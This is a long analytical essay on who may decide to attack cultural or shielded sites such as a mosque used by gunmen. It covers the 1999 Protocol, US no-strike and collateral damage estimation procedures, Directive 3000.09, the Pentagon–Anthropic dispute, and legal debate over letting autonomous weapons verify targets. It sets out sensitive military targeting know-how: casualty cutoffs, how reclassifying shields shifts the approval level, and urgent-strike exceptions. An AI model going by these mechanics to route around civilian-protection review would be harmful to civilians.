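The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Britain and France are all parties to the 1954 Convention. Far fewer military powers have accepted the 1999 clauses. Overheid.nl's August 2026 list of parties includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Iran and Ukraine, but not the United States, Russia, China, India or Israel. Pakistan has signed the 1999 clauses but not ratified them.

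Two states at war may therefore have different obligations. Lebanon has joined the 1999 Protocol and Israel has not, so the Protocol does not govern Israeli attacks in Lebanon unless Israel accepts and applies it. The division clause is the only one of the three that binds the five powers outside the Protocol by treaty, and it mostly does not apply to sites used as cover. When an American, Russian, Chinese, Indian or Israeli officer considers attacking a mosque that enemy soldiers are firing from, these treaties do not normally specify who must decide. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend the battalion rule to every armed force as best practice, but their manual's recommendation is not legally binding.

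### Whether an officer can decide in advance

These clauses matter for autonomous weapons because they are unusually specific about who decides, though their drafters were concerned with seniority. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that the battalion rule exists because more senior officers have better information, more experience and a better grasp of the competing considerations. A supporter of autonomous weapons could reply that software might soon have better information than any lieutenant colonel. That may be a reason to change the treaty, but software does not meet its present requirement of an officer in command of a force.

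The wording seems to allow software that only advises. If the software recommends attacking the mosque and a battalion commander approves, an officer has made the decision. She must still do everything feasible to verify the target and consider whether her soldiers have an alternative. A commander who approves every recommendation within seconds would meet the rank requirement but probably neglect these duties.

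An autonomous weapon raises a harder problem about timing. Suppose the battalion commander studies the mosque at one o'clock and concludes that her soldiers would have no alternative to attacking it if anyone fired from it. She then sends up an autonomous drone set to attack the building if it detects gunfire there. She has made a decision about this mosque, and Article 6 sets no maximum interval between decision and attack. Article 13 requires the highest operational level to order the attack, but it also does not rule out a machine carrying out the order.

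Her conclusion may be out of date by the time the drone attacks. At two o'clock another street may be open, giving her soldiers a way around the mosque. The drone might detect that the shooting has stopped, as the Harpy detects that a radar has stopped emitting. But it could not determine whether the soldiers have a feasible alternative without information about where they are, what they are trying to do and which risks they can accept. Unless somebody keeps checking and can call the drone back, it may attack after the necessity has ended.

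Now suppose she sends the drone to attack any firing position in the district, and it selects the mosque. Article 6 requires that the particular cultural property has become a military objective and that there is no alternative to attacking it. An officer who never considered the mosque cannot have reached either conclusion, so it is hard to argue that she invoked necessity in advance for every building in the district. The exception for urgent circumstances does not change this, because it only allows a less senior officer to decide.

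The battalion clause therefore appears to rule out letting a machine choose a heritage site under a general permission, but not letting it carry out an officer's recent decision about a named site, provided the officer can still respond to changes. This reading follows from the text, though a government could contest it.

The duty to cancel supports the requirement that the officer can still respond. O'Keefe and colleagues infer from it that forces must choose means and methods of attack that they can cancel or suspend, for example by withdrawing an order, holding fire or detonating remotely controlled ordnance before it reaches its target. A drone that circles for an hour and accepts no orders would be hard to reconcile with this rule. The rule cannot be absolute, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But much less can change during a shell's flight than during an hour of circling.

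The clauses are also limited to decisions to attack the site itself, and do not cover every attack that might damage it. In 1991, Iraq placed two fighter aircraft beside the ancient temple at Ur. As O'Keefe and colleagues recount, coalition commanders left them alone, partly because the aircraft had no runway nearby and were of little military use there. The commanders were weighing incidental damage, a judgement the 1999 Protocol does not reserve for an officer of any particular rank. The same would be true if an autonomous weapon attacked an ammunition truck parked beside the mosque.

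An attack on people inside the mosque may not count as an attack on the mosque. A sniper who shoots a gunman through the window is attacking the gunman, while artillery fire that brings down the wall is directed at the building. A small missile through the window is harder to classify. If a force could avoid the battalion clause by naming the gunman as its target, whatever the weapon did to the building, the clause would protect very little. It would be better to apply the clause whenever the attack works by damaging the structure.

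### An afternoon at the mosque

Suppose the mosque dates from the fourteenth century and counts as cultural property, but has neither special nor enhanced protection. The army's government has joined the 1999 Protocol. At two o'clock the four gunmen start firing from an upper window and trap a platoon in the street.

The platoon's lieutenant can order her soldiers to shoot back at the gunmen. She asks the battalion commander for permission to destroy the upper floor. He must first establish that the shots come from the mosque and that stopping them would bring a definite advantage, such as freeing the platoon. He must then look for another way to free it. If the soldiers can leave through a side street under cover of smoke, he may not order an attack on the building, even though it has become a military objective.

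Suppose the soldiers cannot leave because two of them are badly wounded, and no sniper has a view of the window. He may then invoke imperative necessity. He must choose a weapon that limits the damage to the mosque and judge whether the expected harm, including to people in the courtyard, would be excessive. The wounded can hold out for a short time, so at twenty past two the soldiers use a loudspeaker to give the gunmen fifteen minutes to leave.

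At half past two the drone's crew sees all four walk out through the back, so the commander must cancel the attack on the mosque. If they return at three and start firing again, he must make a new decision, because the platoon may by then be somewhere safer.

Other facts would change who may decide. If the mosque were an ordinary building from the 1990s, the battalion clause would not apply, and the lieutenant might be able to order the attack herself under the general rules and her own army's procedures. If the mosque had enhanced protection, the order would have to come from the highest operational level, after a warning and a reasonable time to comply, unless immediate self-defence made that impossible. If contact with headquarters failed while the wounded were dying, the battalion clause would let her, as the officer on the spot, decide whether to attack the fourteenth-century mosque.

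An autonomous drone sent over the district at one o'clock to destroy any firing position might have hit the upper floor at two minutes past two. Even if it had done exactly the damage the battalion commander would later have accepted, the strike would have broken the battalion clause, because no officer had considered whether destroying part of this mosque was necessary.

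## Military rules on who may approve a strike

Apart from the clauses on heritage sites, the law seldom specifies which officer may order an attack. Armed forces settle that themselves, in doctrine, standing instructions and the rules of engagement for each operation. The most detailed public example is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for all the American services. The current edition is classified, according to the trade publication Defense Daily, so details may have changed. The basic arrangement dates back to at least 2009, when a Joint Staff legal briefing, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*, listed one instruction on no-strike places and damage estimates and another on approving sensitive targets.

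### Taking a mosque off the no-strike list

Besides a no-strike list, US commands keep a restricted target list of valid military targets that their forces may attack only within stated limits. The limits may reflect political, intelligence or environmental concerns, or danger to civilians.

Mosques and other religious buildings are on the no-strike list by default. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put them in Category I, the more sensitive of two categories, along with hospitals, schools and refugee camps. Houses, markets and most power stations are in Category II.

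Suppose the four gunmen have been firing from the mosque for weeks. Under the 2015 instruction, moving it to a target list works roughly like this:

1. Intelligence staff gather evidence of the military use, and the commander decides what the building now mainly does.
2. Analysts add a second code to the mosque's database record to mark the hostile use. The original no-strike code stays in the record.
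3. The combatant commander, who is in charge of all US forces in a region, approves the change of status. A designated representative may do so instead, but nobody lower may unless a higher authority allows it.
4. Staff take the mosque off the no-strike list and enter it on the joint target list, or on the restricted list if limits should apply. They record the time and the reason.
5. Before any attack, staff check the target against the latest no-strike list.

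This mosque would fit on the restricted list, because the commander could then limit the strike to a small missile aimed at the upper floor. If people still pray in another part of the building, staff treat it as "dual-use", and analysts include any civilians inside in their estimate of civilian casualties.

On paper, this rule requires approval from a much more senior officer than the battalion commander required by the 1999 Protocol for a strike on a heritage mosque. It also covers ordinary mosques, which the Protocol does not.

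However, the database can become outdated. The mosque legally regains its protection when the gunmen stop using it, but under the instruction, the command keeps the option of striking for as long as the hostile code is in effect. The Joint Chiefs only recommend periodic reviews. If the building shows no sign of returning to its old function after twelve months, commands are supposed to work to delete the no-strike entry. Positive identification just before the attack should catch an outdated code, but an officer in a hurry may trust the record, and software that reads the same database would use the same outdated code.

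### The five levels of a damage estimate

Once the mosque is a valid target, an analyst estimates what a strike would do to the people and buildings around it. The analyst uses a radius from tables of weapon effects to draw a hazard area around the target, then checks that area for anything protected. If there is nothing protected there, the estimate is "low" and the analyst stops. Otherwise, the analyst moves to the next level of analysis, which uses more specific data and places tighter limits on the attack.

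| Level | What the analyst works out |
|---|---|
| 1 | What the target is, and what lies within a radius that covers nearly every non-nuclear US weapon |
| 2 | Whether precision-guided weapons in general would keep protected people and objects out of danger |
| 3 | Whether a particular weapon would do so |
| 4 | Whether it would do so if it exploded inside the target or underground, so that walls or earth absorb the fragments |
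| 5 | How many civilian casualties to expect |

A strike rated "low" can still cause harm. The tables for the first three levels allow a chance of just under 10 per cent that fragments will seriously wound an unprotected person standing at the edge of the hazard area. Level 4 limits blast damage to nearby buildings to less than 1 per cent, assuming that civilians are indoors. That assumption is wrong for thirty people in a courtyard, so analysts have to account for a known outdoor crowd at level 5.

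Each higher level also has drawbacks for the attacker. A force that may use only one warhead with one fuze setting is less likely to succeed, and may have to expose its own people to deliver it. The Joint Chiefs describe the method as balancing danger to civilians against danger to the mission and to friendly forces.

The mosque would go to level 5 in any case, because the instruction requires a casualty estimate whenever a target has human shields who are forced, unaware or of unknown status. The standard worksheet starts from the floor area of each affected building and a table of how many people such buildings usually hold by day, in the evening and at night. If soldiers nearby have a better count, analysts use that instead, but it remains valid only while someone keeps watching.

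### When nine casualties become eleven

Staff then compare the estimate with a threshold called the casualty cutoff value. The Secretary of Defense or the President can set it for an operation, and if neither does, the combatant commander may. If the estimate is above the cutoff, it is classed as "5-High" and the strike goes through a review for sensitive targets. Some of these targets need approval from the Secretary or the President, but existing orders can delegate the decision to someone at a lower level.

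Suppose the orders for this operation set the cutoff at ten civilians, so that a brigade commander may approve strikes up to that number and only the combatant commander may approve anything higher. (These numbers and ranks are invented.) As before, a missile through the mosque's window would hit eleven civilians: three whom the gunmen forced to be there, two who volunteered and six whose reasons nobody knows.

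The Joint Chiefs classify voluntary shields as direct participants in hostilities, so analysts leave them out of the casualty estimate but count everyone whose status is unknown. The estimate comes to nine, so the brigade commander may approve the strike.

Before she does, an informant reports that the gunmen had threatened the two volunteers' families. Both now count as forced shields, which raises the estimate to eleven and moves the decision to the combatant commander. Only the staff's belief about why the two are there has changed, and the missile would still hit the same people. The Joint Chiefs suggest studying people's daily patterns to tell volunteers from captives, but footage of their movements will rarely reveal whether someone has been threatened.

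If staff then find a smaller missile that would hit only two people, the decision returns to the brigade commander. The threshold usefully gave her a reason to look for a less harmful weapon, but unfortunately it also gave her staff a reason to disbelieve the informant.

The instruction is firmer on voluntary shields than the US *Law of War Manual*, which since its 2016 revision has said only that they may in some cases be taking a direct part in hostilities. The instruction predates that revision by a year, and the classified edition may have removed the difference.

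The US may also have dropped the cutoff from its doctrine. Defense Daily reports that it did so in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, thought such numbers were valuable because they force commanders to discuss in advance which civilian casualties they would accept. The argument against the cutoff is that it can stop commanders in the field from ordering strikes they think are justified. Lloyd Austin, a general who later became Secretary of Defense, was known for giving field commanders flexibility. Orders for a particular operation could still tie approval to a casualty estimate, whatever the doctrine now contains.

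### Why the threshold is not a test of proportionality

A cutoff of ten civilian casualties stays the same whether the gunmen have trapped a platoon or are shooting at an empty street, although the military advantage of stopping them is much greater in the first case. If the street is empty, nine casualties could well be excessive, and the brigade commander must then refuse a strike that she has the authority to approve. She would need someone else's approval for a strike expected to cause eleven, even though it might be lawful if the platoon is about to die.

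The Joint Chiefs tell staff to ask five questions before engaging a target. The last is whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and whether the decision needs to go to a higher command. By comparing two numbers, a program could determine whether a higher command must decide, but a person still has to judge how much stopping the gunmen is worth.

The estimate is also less complete than a single number suggests, and the Joint Chiefs warn staff never to present it as a precise "casualty count". It omits several things that could matter at the mosque:

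- **Passers-by.** The method does not cover people whose presence nobody can predict, such as a family walking along the street.
- **Weapon failures.** Analysts assume that the missile works and goes where its crew sends it.
- **Secondary explosions.** Ammunition stored in the mosque could blow up and kill many more people.
- **Recent changes.** Analysts may use images up to 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver, and a market may have opened next door since then.

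The most serious omission is the risk of attacking the wrong target. The method begins after someone has positively identified the target and cannot correct a mistaken identification, so an analyst could do every calculation correctly for a building that no gunman has ever entered. The Joint Chiefs report in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets.

Defense Daily quotes an argument for checking the model's casualty estimates against the results of real strikes. Correcting an overestimate would give commanders more freedom to act, and correcting an underestimate would save civilians.

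### When soldiers are under fire

In the original case the gunmen have only just opened fire, so most of this procedure does not apply. In two situations, the Joint Chiefs allow a force to attack a place on the no-strike list without first changing its status. The first is when intelligence confirms the military use and the strike cannot wait. The second is when soldiers are in contact with the enemy and taking fire from the building. The combatant commander then does not have to approve anything, unless the Secretary of Defense has expressly limited this authority. Whoever may act under the rules of engagement or in self-defence makes the decision, and that could be the platoon's lieutenant.

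The collateral damage estimate is also less thorough. The aircraft's crew, a forward observer or a soldier who directs air strikes can make a "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded method that can increase the risk. They want a certified analyst somewhere in the chain of approval, and they do not normally allow level 4 analysis in the field.

Some weapons need no formal estimate, including tank cannon, heavy machine guns, and many guns and rockets that aircraft fire directly at a target. The danger from these weapons comes mainly from where the rounds land, not from the blast. A tank crew could therefore fire a shell through the mosque's window without the calculation that a drone's guided missile would require, though the crew must still respect distinction and proportionality.

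The estimation procedure does not limit self-defence. The Joint Chiefs add that soldiers should use no more force than they need to respond decisively, and that nobody should delay firing on a lawful target solely because of the procedure.

These exceptions are hard to avoid, since no army will make trapped soldiers wait for a regional headquarters to update a database. The "time-sensitive" exception is more worrying. It requires confirmed military use, but nobody has to be under fire, and once an officer classifies a strike as urgent, a more senior officer no longer has to change the mosque's status. Faster software could make use of this exception more common by finding more targets that seem likely to disappear within minutes.

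### What other armed forces have published

France has also published a method for estimating collateral damage. CICDE (2014), the French forces' joint doctrine centre, presents it as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". NATO takes a similar view of the US method that it has adopted. In all three cases, the estimate is one of the things an officer considers when deciding whether to approve a strike. Under the American cutoff, a high estimate also changes which officer decides. The French description leaves open whether a high estimate should do the same.

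British and French officers in a NATO operation also work under the alliance's rules on target engagement authority. NATO's manual gives no casualty number that applies to every operation.

No Israeli, Chinese or Russian instruction of comparable detail appears to be public. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) repeats a reported Israeli limit in Gaza of up to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking Hamas target, but this is reported practice, not a published rule. The three governments' statements in treaty talks on autonomous weapons mostly concern which weapons states may have, and do not specify which officer could approve a strike on the mosque.

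Even the American documents show only who was supposed to approve a strike and which checks that person was supposed to make. An investigator can use them to ask whether this happened, but they don't record how long the officer looked at the file, how often units relied on the urgent exception, or whether anybody ever overruled an estimate. The newest texts are also secret. Bloomberg's report for NDTV found that the only public joint targeting manual was the 2018 version, though the Pentagon had revised the manual in 2024 and again in April 2026.

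### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The rules above apply when a force considers a particular target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons applies earlier, when officials decide which weapons to develop and field. It dates from 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), was last updated in January 2023. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

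The Department of Defense requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised defences that shoot down missiles fired at a ship or base. The Deputy Secretary can waive a review if there is an urgent military need.

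The 2023 revision made this process easier to follow. It added a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits, Breaking Defense reported. When the department released the revision, an official told the publication that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive therefore does not ban a drone that attacks any firing position it finds in a district. Reviewers would have to decide whether the design leaves enough room for human judgement.

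How much human judgement is enough depends on the meaning of "appropriate". At talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in March 2026, other governments wanted to require "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to the Lieber Institute, US diplomats rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They argued that the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon, the mission and even between functions of the same weapon. A system that defends against drones in a high-threat area might need less human input during use than a munition circling over a city.

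By that reasoning, the mosque calls for more human judgement. But the phrase does not specify whether anyone has to look at the mosque before the drone attacks it, or whether it is enough that an officer considered the district an hour earlier. According to the Lieber Institute's commentary, operators must in practice be able to understand, intervene in and override such systems. This seems stricter than the directive, which allows weapons that need no human intervention after activation.

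The US delegation argued that existing law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that a single fixed standard could hold back forces whose enemies ignore it. A flexible standard is reasonable for weapons as different as a missile interceptor and a circling drone, but it gives commanders very little guidance when a crowd or religious site is used as cover, which is when they need it most.

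A review of the weapon also cannot replace a decision about its use. Officials might approve a drone after tests against armoured vehicles in open country, and a commander might later consider sending it over a town. The commander would have to decide whether it should be used there, under the rules of engagement and the law.

The directive may soon change. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which argued for tighter definitions because people were using the same terms for very different weapons. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

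### What AI companies can refuse

Software suppliers can try to set their own limits by contract. In 2026 this led to a public conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

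Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, and the Pentagon replied that private companies should not dictate how the military conducts its operations (TechRadar, *'Illegal and baseless'*). The Pentagon's point has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier. But Anthropic's objection was also about what its product could safely do, and a manufacturer usually knows more about that than its customer.

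President Trump then told federal agencies to stop dealing with the company, and Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, gave it the formal designation of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic responded with two lawsuits. On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had no real evidence that the company would sabotage its models. Only days before the designation, according to MeriTalk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology.

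A narrower case in the dispute was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington the day after the ruling, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another AI supplier, so a company can refuse to let its own model run an autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon can still buy another company's model to do it.

According to the Lieber Institute, OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon referred to existing policy requirements for human control. The strength of that protection depends on the contract's exact wording. If the contract follows whatever policy is in force, the Pentagon could loosen the limit by rewriting its own directive. If it fixes the policy in force at signing, OpenAI could object to a looser rule, but it would still need to find out how the military was using its software.

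## Legal arguments over leaving the judgement to a machine

A directive or a supplier's contract can keep a machine out of the decision to attack, but the people who wrote it can change it. The law of armed conflict is harder to change, and lawyers disagree about whether it already reserves part of the decision for a person. Much of the dispute concerns the Article 57 duty to verify a target, because other duties depend on it. For example, a commander cannot judge whether a strike would be proportionate without knowing what it would hit.

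### What verifying a target involves

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari divides verification into four parts:

1. Gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings.
2. Assessing how reliable that information is.
3. Characterising the target in law, which means deciding whether it is a military objective that the attacker may strike.
4. Confirming that the weapon is about to hit the same person or object that the attacker has assessed. Sari calls this individuation.

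A drone crew would record the muzzle flashes at the mosque, and staff would check whether they could have come from the roof behind it. An officer would conclude that the shooting had made the building a military objective. Someone would then confirm that the missile was heading for this mosque and not a similar one two streets away.

Sari's argument rests mainly on reading Article 57 as a duty about a specific person or object, not a class of them. An attacker may know that rocket launchers are military objectives and still not know whether the vehicle on the screen is a launcher or, in his example for the Lieber Institute, an ice-cream van. He finds the same approach in the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. The judges looked for credible intelligence that would justify treating the specific target as military, and found none.

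The duty continues until the strike, but it only requires what is feasible, and states disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Sari reports that Norway's manual requires a target to be more likely than not lawful, while France and Spain expect "reasonable certainty". He thinks any fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and the danger of getting it wrong. This is a problem for weapons that select their own targets, because an officer can demand more certainty when there are thirty people outside, but a weapon will do so only if someone anticipated the situation and programmed it to.

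### What Harpy and SPICE-250 do after launch

Sari uses two Israeli weapons, the radar-hunting Harpy and Rafael's SPICE-250, to show how people and machines can share these tasks. The SPICE-250 is a guided munition that compares its camera images with what its software has learned about a type of target. In standard use, an operator assigns a particular target to each weapon before release, so Sari imagines a more independent mission in which the weapon searches an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled artillery at unknown locations.

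| Part of verification | Harpy | SPICE-250 on the imagined mission |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The weapon picks up radar emissions | The weapon searches the area with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required confidence; the weapon tests the match | People set the required confidence; the weapon tests the likeness |
| Characterising the target in law | People do this before launch, for hostile radars as a category | People do this before launch, for each category of target |
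| Individuation | The weapon confirms a particular radar | The weapon confirms a particular vehicle and tracks it until impact |

People do the same kinds of work with both weapons, but the SPICE-250 does more of the task itself than the Harpy does. The Harpy recognises a radar by its emissions, which are what make it a radar. The SPICE-250 relies on visual features that usually go with artillery, so its reliability depends on how well those features distinguish guns from other vehicles. It also has to select one of several candidates and keep track of it. Sari adds that if its software could adjust its own target profile, it would be hard to say whether the weapon was applying a legal category or redefining it.

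In both examples, people can complete the legal characterisation before launch because radars, air defences and artillery are military objectives by nature. With the mosque, an operator could tell a drone to look for buildings from which fighters are shooting, but could not settle before launch whether destroying one would still bring a definite military advantage. A person or a machine therefore has to do some of the legal characterisation after launch.

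### When the attack begins

The ICRC holds that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it, for two reasons. First, people must make the legal assessments, and if the weapon needs no further intervention, they can make them only before activation. Second, the treaty rules on mines provide a precedent, since several duties that usually apply to attacks apply from the moment someone lays a mine.

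On this view, the user must be satisfied at activation that every possible strike will be lawful across the whole area and period of operation, allowing for changes she can reasonably foresee. If a commander wants to send a drone over the district from one o'clock to three, with orders to attack any firing position, she must be satisfied at one o'clock that a strike on the mosque at ten to three would be lawful. She can't know who will be in the courtyard by then, so she may not launch the drone on those terms. The ICRC accepts that such an assessment is possible only under strict limits on targets, area and time.

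Sari considers activation the wrong moment to carry out most of these duties. The proportionality rule requires comparing the harm and advantage of attacking a particular objective, which he argues is impossible before the weapon has selected one. The commander still has these obligations, but she must arrange for something or someone to meet them later.

After a bad strike, an investigator following the ICRC's approach would mainly ask what the commander could foresee at one o'clock. One following Sari's would mainly ask whether the weapon, its operators and their procedures together did what the law required at ten to three. A commander could use Sari's approach to put off hard questions at launch, though Sari would not accept that as an excuse.

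### Three objections to the ICRC

Writing for the Lieber Institute, Sari objects that the ICRC cannot separate the technical tasks it would leave to machines from the legal ones it would not, because a weapon that compares a signal with its library and tests the match is already doing part of what Article 57 requires. The ICRC's best answer is that a person can use a machine's output without handing over the judgement, as a commander does when relying on a rangefinder. Under the ICRC's position, only people may decide whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for it. This answer works well for the Harpy but badly for a drone that must determine whether a mosque has become a military objective, because the drone's output would itself be the legal conclusion.

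His second objection is that nobody can classify a target that does not yet exist as a target, so no user can finish verification at activation. The ICRC could reply that a user can sometimes know in advance that whatever the weapon hits will be a military objective. If only the enemy's air defences emit a certain signal within a stretch of sea, the user knows this about any source the Harpy hits, without knowing which one it will be. Sari would probably insist that this is still reasoning about a category. But it protects civilians as well as individual identification would, provided that only the air defences emit the signal, which is very unlikely in a town.

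The third objection draws on the ICRC's own statements. The ICRC opposes classifying objects in advance and wants attackers to keep collecting information during an attack where feasible. Sari argues that if the attack starts at activation, a weapon that selects its own targets must collect that information itself. But the ICRC also wants users to be able to watch an autonomous weapon, intervene and switch it off. A person with enough time and a working link could therefore do some of the continuing work, even though the weapon does not need permission to fire. For weapons that allow no such supervision, the ICRC relies on self-destruction or self-neutralisation, which supports Sari's point that machines must take some of the later precautions.

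Sari goes further, arguing that if people had to make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, because part of verification can only happen afterwards. He notes that a few scholars accept this result, but the ICRC and most states do not. He concludes that the law permits some delegation, and that the test is whether the machine performs the task to the standard the law requires of people.

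That conclusion is convincing for radars. It is less clear that the text of Article 57 supports it more generally. Sari says that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" identifies who owes the duty, not which tools they may use. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, report a wider range of views from a workshop of 27 legal experts in Stockholm. Participants broadly agreed that attackers may rely on autonomous functions to some extent, and gave four reasons for limits:

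- Some rules expressly address people.
- Nobody can hold a machine accountable.
- Some judgements depend on context that technical indicators cannot capture.
- Unlimited reliance would offend the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that appeals to "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience".

The experts also discussed the rule that an attacker must presume civilian status in case of doubt. Sari thinks a weapon can apply this rule by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. Most of the workshop's participants accepted that programmers might encode doubt in this way, but only as a safeguard in addition to a person's judgement. Their position is safer at the mosque, because a drone could detect muzzle flashes with 99 per cent confidence and have no measure of doubt about whether destroying the building would achieve anything.

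Sari's position still requires human involvement, other things being equal, when people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, because the attacker must do everything feasible to verify it. He would allow full delegation of verification only if the machine can meet the required standard and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. Speed can count as such a benefit, since a target may disappear while someone checks it. The ICRC is stricter about speed. It says an attacker cannot use a weapon's speed to excuse skipping a precaution if another available weapon would have left time for it.

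### Return control, delegate or disengage

If some duties arise only after launch, Sari sees three ways to design for them. The weapon can return control to a person, make the assessments itself, or break off the attack whenever it encounters a situation it cannot handle.

Suppose the commander launches her drone at 1:00, and the mosque has no heritage status. At 2:00, the four gunmen open fire on a platoon. At 2:05, people leaving prayers join the thirty in the courtyard, bringing the total to eighty. At 2:10, the platoon escapes through a side street, but the gunmen keep shooting.

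If the drone returns control, it reports the muzzle flashes at two and sends its video to an officer. She sees the courtyard fill, calls the platoon and learns that it is out of danger, so she has little reason to attack. Sari calls this option "operationally self-defeating" because it slows the weapon down. That criticism seems too strong for the mosque, because a remotely operated drone would need a similar pause anyway. The delay would matter more if the platoon were still trapped. Designers also have to decide what the drone does if the enemy jams the link and no answer comes, since a drone that fires by default has not really returned control.

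If the commander delegates the assessments, the drone must apply the whole legal test. It may be able to count eighty people in the open, but it would also have to detect that the platoon had escaped and assess what that meant for the test. Sari himself reports wide agreement that current systems cannot make the judgements that proportionality requires.

Disengaging requires the least from the software, which only has to detect people near the target and direct the drone elsewhere. Sari mainly worries that such a weapon would be of limited use, since it would have to avoid incidental damage to civilian objects as well as harm to people. Over a town, it might hardly ever fire. Another risk is that the drone can only avoid people it detects, and a roof hides anyone inside the mosque. It would be safer to load the no-strike list and make the drone avoid the building altogether, however empty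 it looks.

The arrangement that best fits the law in the case of the mosque probably combines returning control with disengaging. The drone would hold fire by default, send what it had seen to an officer and attack only if she approved that specific strike. It might still search the district by itself, but it would no longer be autonomous in attacking the mosque, because it could not select and engage it without human intervention.

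### The ICRC's two proposed limits

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) offers treaty wording for two limits on autonomous weapons that would go beyond existing law. The group discusses these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The first limit would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, as earlier drafts of the group's text did.

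The argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people is that a person's legal status can change quickly and a sensor can detect little of it. A fighter becomes protected when he surrenders or when wounds leave him defenceless. In an ICRC example, a sensor tracking movement may mistake a soldier laying down his weapon for one about to raise it. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, and others as a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base can become a lawful target if he is doing it to help the enemy, but not if he is simply stealing.

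The ICRC adds that swarms of such weapons could keep hitting people already wounded, which would break the rule against leaving no survivors. It also fears that police forces or criminals would acquire them. The main precedent it cites is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which left anti-vehicle mines lawful.

The limit on objects exists because an object's status can change before the weapon reaches it. A tank or military radar will almost certainly still be a military objective by then, but a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the moment of the strike, so she cannot make sure that it happens while the soldiers are aboard.

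A mosque is never a military objective by nature, so the second limit would bar an autonomous weapon from selecting and attacking it, even if the gunmen were firing from the window and the courtyard were empty. The ban on targeting people would stop such a weapon from targeting the gunmen. The army could still attack them with rifles, a remotely operated drone or a missile aimed at a target an officer had chosen.

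Restricting autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature would not always protect the crowd. If the gunmen parked a tank in the courtyard, the tank would be a military objective by nature, even with thirty civilians around it. An autonomous weapon could identify the tank correctly and still kill most of them. The ICRC's position paper addresses this by also restricting the weapons to situations in which no civilians or civilian objects are present. For shielded targets, that restriction may matter more than the one on the kind of object.

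### The case for letting machines do it

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, challenges the idea that weapons with poor judgement are unlawful in themselves, arguing that the principle of distinction governs how people use weapons. A bomb cannot tell a soldier from a cleaner either, and the law places that burden on whoever drops it.

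The article's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. The article assumes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. An attacker can use a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone would kill every soldier and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The article concludes that the attacker must use the drone, because Article 57 requires the means that causes less harm to civilians.

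A critic could object that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone picks them out and shoots them. The article replies that only people can attack. On this view, the drone merely executes a process after launch, much as a shell follows its path, and the attacker has directed it at a lawful target, the command centre. The article agrees with the ICRC that the launch is the human act to judge, but draws the opposite conclusion about what a person may then leave to the machine.

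The reply is too hasty, because the drone selects individual people rather than damaging the building as a bomb would, and on Sari's account somebody must verify each of them. But the comparison of outcomes is still a serious argument. Suppose that at the mosque a missile would kill eleven civilians, while an autonomous drone would mistake two men with walking sticks for gunmen. If those were the only means of saving the platoon, insisting on the missile would be hard to defend. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would nevertheless rule out the drone.

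An attacker will often have options other than the missile and the autonomous drone. An armed drone with a camera could usually send its pictures to an operator, who might recognise a walking stick. If that is feasible and spares the two men, Article 57 favours the remotely operated drone over both alternatives. The argument for the autonomous drone is strongest when jamming makes remote control impossible, soldiers cannot get closer and waiting would lead to deaths. Such cases may occur, but comparing only the missile and the autonomous drone makes the argument seem to apply more widely than it does.

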